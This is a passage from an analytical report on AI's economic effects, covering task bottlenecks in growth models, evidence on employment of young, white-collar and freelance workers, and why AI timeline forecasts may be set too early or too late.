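The finding depends heavily on one AI system, Deep Research, to estimate how quickly tasks were automated in the past. If tasks were automated only half as fast as it judged, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. That would undermine the historical estimate of how much bottlenecks matter, but not the argument that they matter.

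Jones and Tonetti use their model to project two futures, in which automation also speeds up research:

| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement relative to people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Grows without limit before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

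In both futures, growth speeds up because automation produces more ideas, and ideas produce more automation. If people always had to do a few essential tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that bottlenecks may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since damaging one essential link, such as the financial system, can be very harmful.

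GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, allows much faster change. In the model, whose assumptions users can change, investment in computing improves AI, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. Jones and Tonetti count Epoch AI among the researchers who highlight the possibility of explosive growth. Such growth is possible because AI workers, unlike people, can be added by spending more money. Once AI does every task, extra output can buy more AI workers, which produce more output, and no human task slows this growth.

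The two camps disagree about how strong the bottlenecks are and how fast tasks will be automated. With σ at 0.3, going from 50% to 90% of tasks automated raises the ceiling on output about tenfold. That is growth of about 6% a year over 40 years, or about 26% a year over ten. Even with bottlenecks as strong as Jones and Tonetti assume, growth could be very fast for a time if AI takes over tasks quickly and workers move to the remaining tasks just as quickly.

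*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), which forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, attributes it partly to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that automation will come late. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that even in an economy heading for full automation, people's share of the tasks shrinks slowly in the long run, yet growth can be explosive while wages stagnate.

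### Getting round the human tasks

Instead of automating a bottleneck task, producers can sometimes redesign the work so that nobody needs to do it. Imas describes "dark warehouses" that run around the clock with very few people because they were designed for machines from the start. A robot that struggles in an ordinary warehouse may manage easily in one of these. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by treating a new method as a new way of doing an old task, as when farmers replaced hand tilling with an ox and then a tractor. The tasks people do today are therefore a poor guide to which tasks will remain bottlenecks. Redesign works less well when the customer is paying for a person, as in professional sport, or when the law requires one.

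Customers can also switch to different products. If people came to prefer films that AI makes without people, the shortage of human editors would stop mattering. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's products and people's products were 1 or more, unlimited output of AI's products would make total output unlimited. Even at σ = 0.75, Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive work gives an economy 3.4 times as large, compared with 1.18 times as large at σ = 0.3.

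So far, as machines have made some things cheap, people have tended to spend a larger share of their income on what still takes human time, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. New technology also creates work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, model an economy in which new versions of tasks keep appearing, and people have the advantage in them. These tasks help workers but could also add bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti added new products to a version of their model and got many of the same predictions.

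The estimates of σ may also not hold under near-full automation, because they come from modest changes in wages and prices. Small errors in σ would then change the ceiling on output a great deal. When AI does 90% of tasks and the workers move to the rest, the ceiling is 27 times today's output at σ = 0.3, 100 times at 0.5 and about 2,150 times at 0.7. Redesigned work and new products could raise σ as firms gain experience with AI. σ could also fall if the last human tasks are decisions that courts, regulators or customers won't accept from a machine, and near σ = 0 the ceiling would be only ten times today's output.

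## Productivity, employment and pay so far

If the tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from the tasks it can, total employment should hardly change even when AI is widely used, and losses of work and pay should be concentrated where a client or employer can hand over a whole piece of work. If AI is gaining the missing abilities, those losses should spread to experienced workers and larger projects, and output per worker should climb quickly. Small effects don't prove that abilities are missing, though, because the productivity J-curve would also hide the gains for a while.

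### Danish workers

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied whether AI chatbots had affected pay and hours in Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, and employers who encouraged chatbot use with those who didn't. Chatbot use was common, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence, put the economic effects at less than 1%.

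AI users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. This is compatible with the productivity gains of 15% to 30% in field experiments, because those experiments measure only the tasks that AI helps with. Someone who uses AI for a tenth of their work, and does that part 25% faster, saves only 2% of their working time.

The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 could not operate a computer or work alone for hours, so the Danish results apply to AI used as an assistant. Unions and employers also negotiate much of Danish pay collectively, which could delay any effect on wages.

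### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, on millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%.

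In a simple comparison, unrelated trouble at firms that happened to employ many young programmers could look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a rise in its borrowing costs. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations still fell 16% relative to the least exposed ones. Part of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that one in six lost a job.

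Three further results fit the idea that losses come where employers can hand work over:

- Employment of young workers fell where people mostly used AI to automate the occupation's tasks, and grew where they mostly used it to assist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged this from people's requests to Claude.
- Exposure scores did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models came into wide use, even when unemployment jumped during the pandemic.
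- Annual salaries followed similar trends whatever a worker's age or exposure. Firms seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less.

The estimated gap has grown with each edition of the study, from 13% in August 2025 to 16% that November and 19% by August 2026, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. The first increase came within three months, so some of it probably reflects changes in the data or method. The later increase is better evidence of a trend, because the 2026 paper found that the gap kept widening until the middle of that year.

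They also found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* reports a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and employment growth of around 6% since late 2022. A large loss of jobs among young workers can have little effect on a total like this. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations were 2% of all workers, losing 19% of their jobs would lower total employment by less than 0.4%.

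Workers' accounts also suggest the total effect is small. A poll of 1,250 employed adults, reported in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), found that about 3% had lost a job because of AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created. But polling only employed people leaves out anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another.

### Why beginners

In experiments, AI tends to help beginners most, at least on simple tasks, yet beginners have lost the most jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that some of the gain may come from beginners submitting AI's output unchanged. If so, the experiments measured how well AI does a beginner's work, and an employer might conclude that the beginner isn't needed.

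Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI mainly replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from books and courses. New graduates have plenty of this but little of the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. This supports the first premise, that jobs need abilities other than reasoning, because the workers who have kept their jobs are the most likely to have them. However, experience protected workers without a college degree less. In occupations with few graduates, employment in exposed and less exposed jobs diverged for workers up to the age of 40.

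### Interest rates or AI

The main criticism of the study concerns timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. They argue that its timing better matches the rise in interest rates. Fortune (2026) lists other possible causes, including over-hiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic.

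Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Their monthly tracker, run with ADP's research arm, shows the same pattern after controlling for interest rates and remote work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*.

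Controlling for each firm's circumstances doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a firm facing higher borrowing costs may cancel software projects before it cuts reception staff. But the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and the gap was still widening almost two years later. The critics are probably right about how the decline started, but interest rates look like a weaker explanation for the years since.

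Brookings reports on a study that seems to contradict the payroll results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used a government household survey and found that unemployment rose less among workers in more exposed occupations. That survey is much smaller than ADP's data, so it provides little evidence about narrow age groups. Unemployment figures also classify people by their last job, so a graduate who trained as a programmer and never found a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. A fall in hiring could therefore leave the unemployment rate for programmers unchanged.

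### The missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, found that people in a much larger group were also not being hired. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, wrote it with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if employment had stayed on its 2005 to 2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report describes the missing workers as "not being hired in the first place."

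In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

The size of the shortfall depends on which trend it is measured against. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the core white-collar sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, and that their employment has fallen 1.9% since November 2022. If that faster pace is the baseline, the shortfall after three years would be about 2.3 million jobs. Both figures are gaps from a projected trend, and nobody knows whether employment would have followed that trend without AI.

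The Burning Glass researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, and name interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. Each explanation fits part of the evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022 | The gap for young workers kept widening after rates came down |
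| Correction of over-hiring | White-collar employment peaked in late 2022, after a hiring boom | Employment is now well below its old path; the young workers' gap remains without technology firms |
| AI | Losses fall on beginners in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks | The decline began before AI tools could do much of the work |

Over-hiring can explain why employment returned to its earlier path, but not why it fell 1.5 million below that path, unless firms cut far too much and didn't correct the mistake for years. AI can't explain the first months of the decline, since white-collar employment peaked in the month ChatGPT came out. None of these studies divides the 1.5 million among the three causes. The evidence that AI reduced employment is strongest for young workers since about 2024 and weak for white-collar workers as a whole.

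### Freelance work

AI's effects should appear on freelance platforms sooner than in payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. Freelance contracts are also often for single tasks that the client has already separated from other work, so they resemble the weak bundles that AI can take over most easily.

Demand for some freelance work fell within a year of ChatGPT's launch. Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* describes a study of more than 3 million postings from about a year before and a year after the launch. Jobs writing "About Us" pages for websites fell by 50%, and translation jobs fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the language.

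Freelancers have continued to lose work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, cites the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers said early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less.

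These raw counts include declines from every cause, such as a weak economy or clients moving to another platform. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA found a much smaller decline in Upwork data on 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

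The UCLA study also found that a freelancer's profile, education, work history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the exposed categories, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to see less difference between a good freelancer and an average one when both can use AI, so they pick the cheaper one. Experience therefore seems to protect freelancers less than it protects employees, who do many connected tasks for one employer.

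AI was reducing demand for freelancers even when the best system still failed at nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects are mostly visual or audio work, but the clients who stopped hiring freelancers wanted short pieces of text. A client who needs a routine translation may also accept lower quality than a professional would deliver.

In November 2026 OpenAI and Upwork published a more positive study, described in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*. The study found that clients now want a different mix of services, that freelancers' skills are being combined in new ways, and that projects involving AI have bigger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. After adjusting for the type of work and the month, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings. Posted hourly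 rates were only 1.5% higher, while freelancers on hourly contracts recorded about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

Working 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would bring in about 43% more money, so the larger budgets seem to reflect bigger projects, not better hourly pay. The figures also show only an association, and clients with larger budgets may be more likely to ask for AI. The comparison covers only projects that clients still post, which leaves out the jobs that clients now do themselves.

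The two companies produced the study themselves, and both benefit if freelancers see AI as a source of work. Upwork is also an OpenAI customer and, according to OpenAI, uses its models to detect fraudulent job posts. Upwork's figures for early 2026, reported by Huxiu, are less encouraging. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, but average earnings per contract fell 13%. The study's finding and these figures can both be true if AI-related projects still pay more than other projects but less than they did a year ago.

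### Asking for help or handing over the task

Economists have started to measure whether people use AI to assist them or to do the task for them, because the difference matters a lot in the payroll data. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) looks at tasks outside a person's own occupation, such as a marketer writing code. According to ifeng's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), the researchers analysed more than 1.5 million work-related ChatGPT messages that US users sent between April and July 2026. They identified each user's occupation from the role or department given at sign-up for ChatGPT's business version.

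When people wrote to the AI about work that wasn't theirs, their messages were about 20 characters shorter on average and more often included examples and background. They also asked the AI to do the work more than to teach them how, which the researchers call borrowing expertise.

The researchers also followed about 6,200 workers over the four months. The share of their AI work made up of tasks from other occupations that they had already tried rose from 13.1% in April to 25.9% in July. Part of this rise is automatic, because a longer record contains more earlier tasks to repeat. A better measure is the chance of using AI for such a task in a given month, which was 23.6% for people who had done so the month before and 8.4% for similar people who had not.

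Employment statistics would mostly miss this kind of handover. If a marketer gets a chart from ChatGPT instead of asking an analyst, nobody loses a job that day, but the firm may later decide not to hire another analyst. The messages don't show whether the marketer checked or redid the chart, so they don't establish that AI did the task without help. They also cover only OpenAI's customers. In October the company released data on ChatGPT use for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. In *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), OpenAI invites researchers to match these data with other economic indicators.

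### Output per worker

The core white-collar sectors (finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services) produce more than 40% of US GDP with 20% of the country's workers. Axios reports that their output has kept growing since late 2022 while their employment has shrunk. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, argues that these sectors have become the main source of an economy-wide surge in productivity.

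By a rough calculation, if these sectors had kept adding 569,000 jobs a year instead of cutting jobs, they would have gained about 775,000 more workers a year than they did, or about 0.5% of all US workers. If their output grew as fast as it would have with those extra people, the labor saved would raise output per worker in the whole economy by about half a percentage point a year.

AI's share of that saving is disputed. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) attributes the fall in office jobs to the correction of pandemic over-hiring, to streamlining, and to automation that includes AI. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 and dismissed some of them in 2023 would raise its output per worker without any new technology. If AI accounted for a fifth of the saving, it would be adding about 0.1 percentage points a year, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. Even if AI accounted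 for all of the saving, it would be adding less than the 0.7 points that Aghion and Bunel calculated.

Even the larger number is far from explosive growth. It fits an economy in which AI saves labour on some tasks while people still do the rest, but it also fits one in the early part of the J-curve, and national figures aren't enough to tell the two apart.

### What the records miss

Employment changes slowly even when employers react at once. Suppose a firm replaces a quarter of its junior staff every year and cuts junior hiring by 20%. After one year it has 5% fewer juniors, and after two years about 9% fewer. The decline takes many years to approach the full 20%, and by then the firm may have changed its policy several times. This is why Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, advises watching hiring as well as layoffs. Lorica concludes from the evidence that AI is changing work faster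 than it is changing employment.

Averages over an occupation can also hide opposite changes. If half of a country's customer service departments handed simple questions to AI and cut staff, while the other half used AI to offer better service and hired, total customer service employment might not change. A company deciding which approach to take would learn nothing useful from the national figure.

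The most serious limitation is that the data reflect the use of older models. The payroll data end in June 2026, the OpenAI and Upwork price data in April, and the UCLA data in March. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about tenfold since February. Even a perfect study of the spring labour market would therefore measure the effects of systems that failed on nearly all of the index's projects. Firms have had only weeks to react to systems that complete two in five.

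## Why forecasts may underestimate the gap

Employment and pay records lag well behind the newest AI systems, so anyone asking when AI will do whole jobs has to rely on forecasts. According to the fourth premise, forecasters tend to set the date too early because they give too little weight to abilities other than reasoning. Five things could cause this error: the trend they extend, the tasks that benchmarks cover, skills that outsiders don't notice, the wording of survey questions, and the kind of people who answer them. None of these proves that a particular forecast is wrong.

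### The choice of trend

To predict when AI will fully automate remote work, a forecaster needs a measure that grows steadily and a level at which AI would be doing all of the work. Erdil argued in 2025 that no benchmark provides both. Other measures do, but they give very different dates. Workers' share of US income, which automation should reduce, has changed so slowly that extending the trend puts full automation a century or more away.

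Erdil considered revenue the most reliable guide. NVIDIA's was the best to use, because the company publishes its accounts every quarter and sells chips to AI laboratories and large technology firms alike. The calculation has four steps:

1. Remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. Erdil took this as the revenue that would correspond to AI doing all their work.
2. In late 2024 NVIDIA's sales were running at about $140 billion a year.
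3. Getting from there to $20 trillion takes a little over seven doublings.
4. At about one doubling a year, that takes seven to eight years from April 2025, so until 2032 or 2033.

This assumes no slowdown, which Erdil called unrealistic. Since early 2023, NVIDIA's annualized sales had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, they would take almost 250 years to reach $20 trillion, an estimate Erdil thought far too pessimistic.

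Erdil chose a path in between, assuming that the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time sales doubled, rather than by half as it does on a straight line. If the first doubling took one year, the second would take 1.4 years and the seventh 8.5, and all seven would take about 26 years. Erdil's own median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. The precedent was the internet, whose companies doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s before growth slowed tenfold.

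NVIDIA's sales have since grown faster than Erdil expected. They were $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 62% from a year before, and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 103%. The latest figure is a rate of $463 billion a year, about 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. At the past year's growth rate, sales would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, so the version without a slowdown still gives roughly the same date. The latest quarter added $78 billion to the yearly rate, four times the amount in the straight-line version. If every quarter added that much, sales would still take about 62 years to reach $20 trillion.

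The $20 trillion threshold is the weakest step. AI that could do all remote work would probably cost much less than the people it replaced. If it cost a tenth of their wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and NVIDIA's sales would pass it in late 2028. But companies buy chips partly in the hope of future earnings, so sales could also grow faster than AI's abilities and then collapse. And $20 trillion is about a fifth of today's world output, so steady growth to that level is hard to believe.

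Other forecasters extrapolate trends in coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that used METR's time horizons to forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. This kind of trend is much more regular than the trend in revenue, but it covers only software.

Erdil's complaint about benchmarks is less true than it was. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's output on over 6,000 text tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

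The Remote Labor Index, which didn't exist when Erdil wrote, gives a faster trend. Its best score went from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, so the odds of an acceptable project rose about 27-fold in 13 months. If the odds kept rising at that rate, the score would reach 95% by the end of 2027. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the index leaves out work with other people. Still, the trends that come closest to measuring real work give earlier dates than Erdil's revenue trend.

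### Tests of what is easy to grade

Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need grades that are easy to produce and hard to dispute, so the tasks that are easiest for researchers to test are also the easiest for developers to train AI on. Benchmark scores therefore come mostly from the kind of work AI does best.

Hong and colleagues add that test makers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without reference to what a human worker can do. Developers also sometimes train models specifically for the tests. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says companies spend billions of dollars on doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers in the areas that benchmarks cover. Millidge compared this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into programs. The need for so much expert-written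 material led Millidge to expect human-level AI somewhat later.

Suppose half of a job's tasks are easy to grade, and a benchmark tests only those. AI succeeds on 90% of them and 30% of the others, so it can do 60% of the job. A year later, it succeeds on 97% and 40%. A forecaster who looked only at the benchmark would expect full automation within months, even though AI could still do less than 70% of the job.

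This effect appears in tests. METR found that agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic checks. The models that met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria produced no work that Epoch would have accepted from an employee.

However, forecasters mostly know about this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted 2025 benchmark scores about equally well, and the second group's small advantage was not statistically significant. They disagree about what the scores imply for work. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Erdil could accept the same benchmark forecast and still disagree by decades about when work will be automated.

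Selection also can't explain progress on tests that are hard to grade. People judge each project in the Remote Labor Index individually, and the best score more than doubled between September and November 2026. Training for a test can also teach a useful skill. A model that has practised thousands of spreadsheet tasks is better at spreadsheets, even if the practice was meant to raise a test score.

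### Skills that outsiders don't see

People usually know other people's jobs from short descriptions, which make the work sound simpler than it is. In Patel's macrophage example, the AI researcher thought the task was a textbook image problem because the biologist's description left out how differently laboratories prepare their slides.

Training a model for one such task is possible but rarely worthwhile. Suppose a custom model costs $10,000 and saves ten minutes a day for a biologist who earns $60 an hour. It saves $2,500 a year, so it takes four years to pay for itself, and by then the laboratory may have changed its methods. Patel estimates that people do about a hundred things a day that need judgment or knowledge picked up at work. A forecaster who counts only the large, easily named tasks in a job will miss most of these things.

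Patel cites his own past expectations as evidence. He writes that someone who saw Google's Gemini 3 in 2020 would reasonably have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. General understanding, learning from a few examples and then reasoning each seemed to be the last missing ability, but the jobs remained after models acquired each one. He therefore thought some moving of the goalposts was justified. He expected that by 2030 models would be much better at learning on the job and AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but something else would turn out to be missing.

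Forecasters can also misjudge a job by picturing an average worker. Patel argues that in white-collar work a few excellent people produce a disproportionate share of the value, whereas copies of a model are all about equally good. A model that matches the median employee would then add less than a comparison with that employee suggests. By the same reasoning, its effect could become very large once it matches the best employees.

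Patel's history shows that people have missed requirements before, but it doesn't show how many are left. If only a few are left, each new ability brings full automation much closer, and an observer who always expects one more obstacle will eventually be wrong. Some overlooked skills may also be easier to supply than they seem. A few rounds of notes taught the financial agents in FinEvo-Bench much of what their grader wanted, and a laboratory that wanted AI to read its slides could prepare them in a standard way.

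### Every task or every occupation

The largest published survey of AI researchers' forecasts produced very different dates for two milestones that sound like the same event. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One group estimated when machines without human help would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another estimated when this would be true of every occupation. Both questions excluded work where being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

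| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer in 2023: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer in 2023: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The last two rows come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalysed the raw answers. They show that the statistics used to combine the answers don't cause the gap.

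An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date for occupations to the time companies need to put AI to use, but the survey's instruction to ignore adoption rules this out. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why the dates differ.

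The occupation question may have made researchers think about what jobs involve. Before answering it, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may remember requirements that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If so, forecasts about tasks in general are too early for the reason given in the fourth premise.

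The other possibility is that the forecasts are unstable. When survey respondents were asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they were asked for the probability by a given year, their answers implied 34 years. The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single year. Researchers also estimated how far their own field had come towards human level, and extending that progress gave 19 years, close to the forecast for tasks.

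Both explanations are probably partly right. Thinking about whole jobs seems to have led the experts to give later dates, which fits the idea that people overlook what jobs need, but a 70-year difference is too large to be a measure of what they overlook. Adamczewski also found that news and other accounts have reported the task date far more often than the occupation date, so the public has mostly heard the earlier one. The reanalysis combines both questions and gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

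These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, announced in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were coming soon, but in early 2026 the forecasting review still used the 2023 figures as the most recent. AI Impacts recommends treating all of these answers as rough estimates.

### Who makes the forecast

People inside the AI industry usually expect much faster change than people outside it. Erdil's 2025 examples were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything in two to three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought this might take more than a century.

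Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of the US public. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups therefore had very similar views of the consequences, and mainly disagreed about what AI would be able to do.

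Both groups were judging their own jobs, so the difference can't come only from outsiders underrating other people's work. Much of the work at an AI company is programming and analysis, which AI does best, and the company has already connected its agents to the systems they need. Its staff may generalise too readily from this experience, but they also know better than most people what the strongest models can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less.

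The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The definition had three conditions:

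- The system is on sale commercially.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens this century. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Reports often leave out that these dates assume it happens this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only around 2057.

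These dates are later than Anthropic's staff expect partly because the question is much harder. AI could do 80% of a programmer's work long before it beat the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation. The panel also had to forecast when its own members would agree that this had happened, which might be years after the event. But the definition allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and those tasks could still greatly limit output.

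Superforecasters earned the name by predicting geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and studies found that they stayed accurate for years. This is good evidence of general forecasting skill, but expecting little to change may work better for elections and wars than for a technology that, by some measures, doubles every few months. The panel has revised its views, but slowly. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

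The survey closed before AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem and before most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index, so the same people might give earlier dates now. Specialists who forecast AI full-time have since moved their dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. This forecast covers only one occupation, so it could be right without contradicting a panel that expects automating every office occupation to take decades.

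### Mistaking a current weakness for a lasting one

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that AI will still be unable to do at the forecast date what it can't do today. The best system failed at 96% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index in February 2026 but only 59% by November, so the February result was a poor basis for concluding that visual and audio work was safe for many years. Patel's complaint that models couldn't keep feedback between sessions was out of date after about a year.

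The same five influences can also make a forecast date too late. Erdil's straight-line extrapolation of NVIDIA's growth was out of date within 18 months. Researchers often fill a new benchmark with tasks that current models fail, which makes AI look weaker than it is across a whole job. A survey that begins with surgeons may draw attention to the hardest cases, and workers who know every detail of their jobs may never have used the best models.

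Recent experience supports this objection. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. But a forecaster can underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate how much it will change work. Patel described this pattern in December 2025, writing that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted.

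Recent news also seems to influence forecasters heavily. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individuals over time, since a group's average can change just because different people join it. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. It is sensible to revise a forecast on new evidence, but a date that moves back and forth within two years can't rest on a firm estimate of how long the missing abilities will take to develop.

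Forecasters can learn more from how each weakness has responded to work on it than from the length of the list. OpenAI's score on office workflows more than doubled between two models after the company trained for those workflows. By contrast, the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested got no better over two years at telling their successes from their failures on GAIA. Forecasters have more reason to expect the second problem to last, although nobody knows how hard developers have tried to fix it.

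## How past forecasts turned out

Enough predictions about AI have now reached their target dates to check whether forecasters set those dates too early. Some predicted that AI would replace people in a job, some predicted how much it would speed people up, and some predicted what AI systems would be able to do. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

### Replacing people

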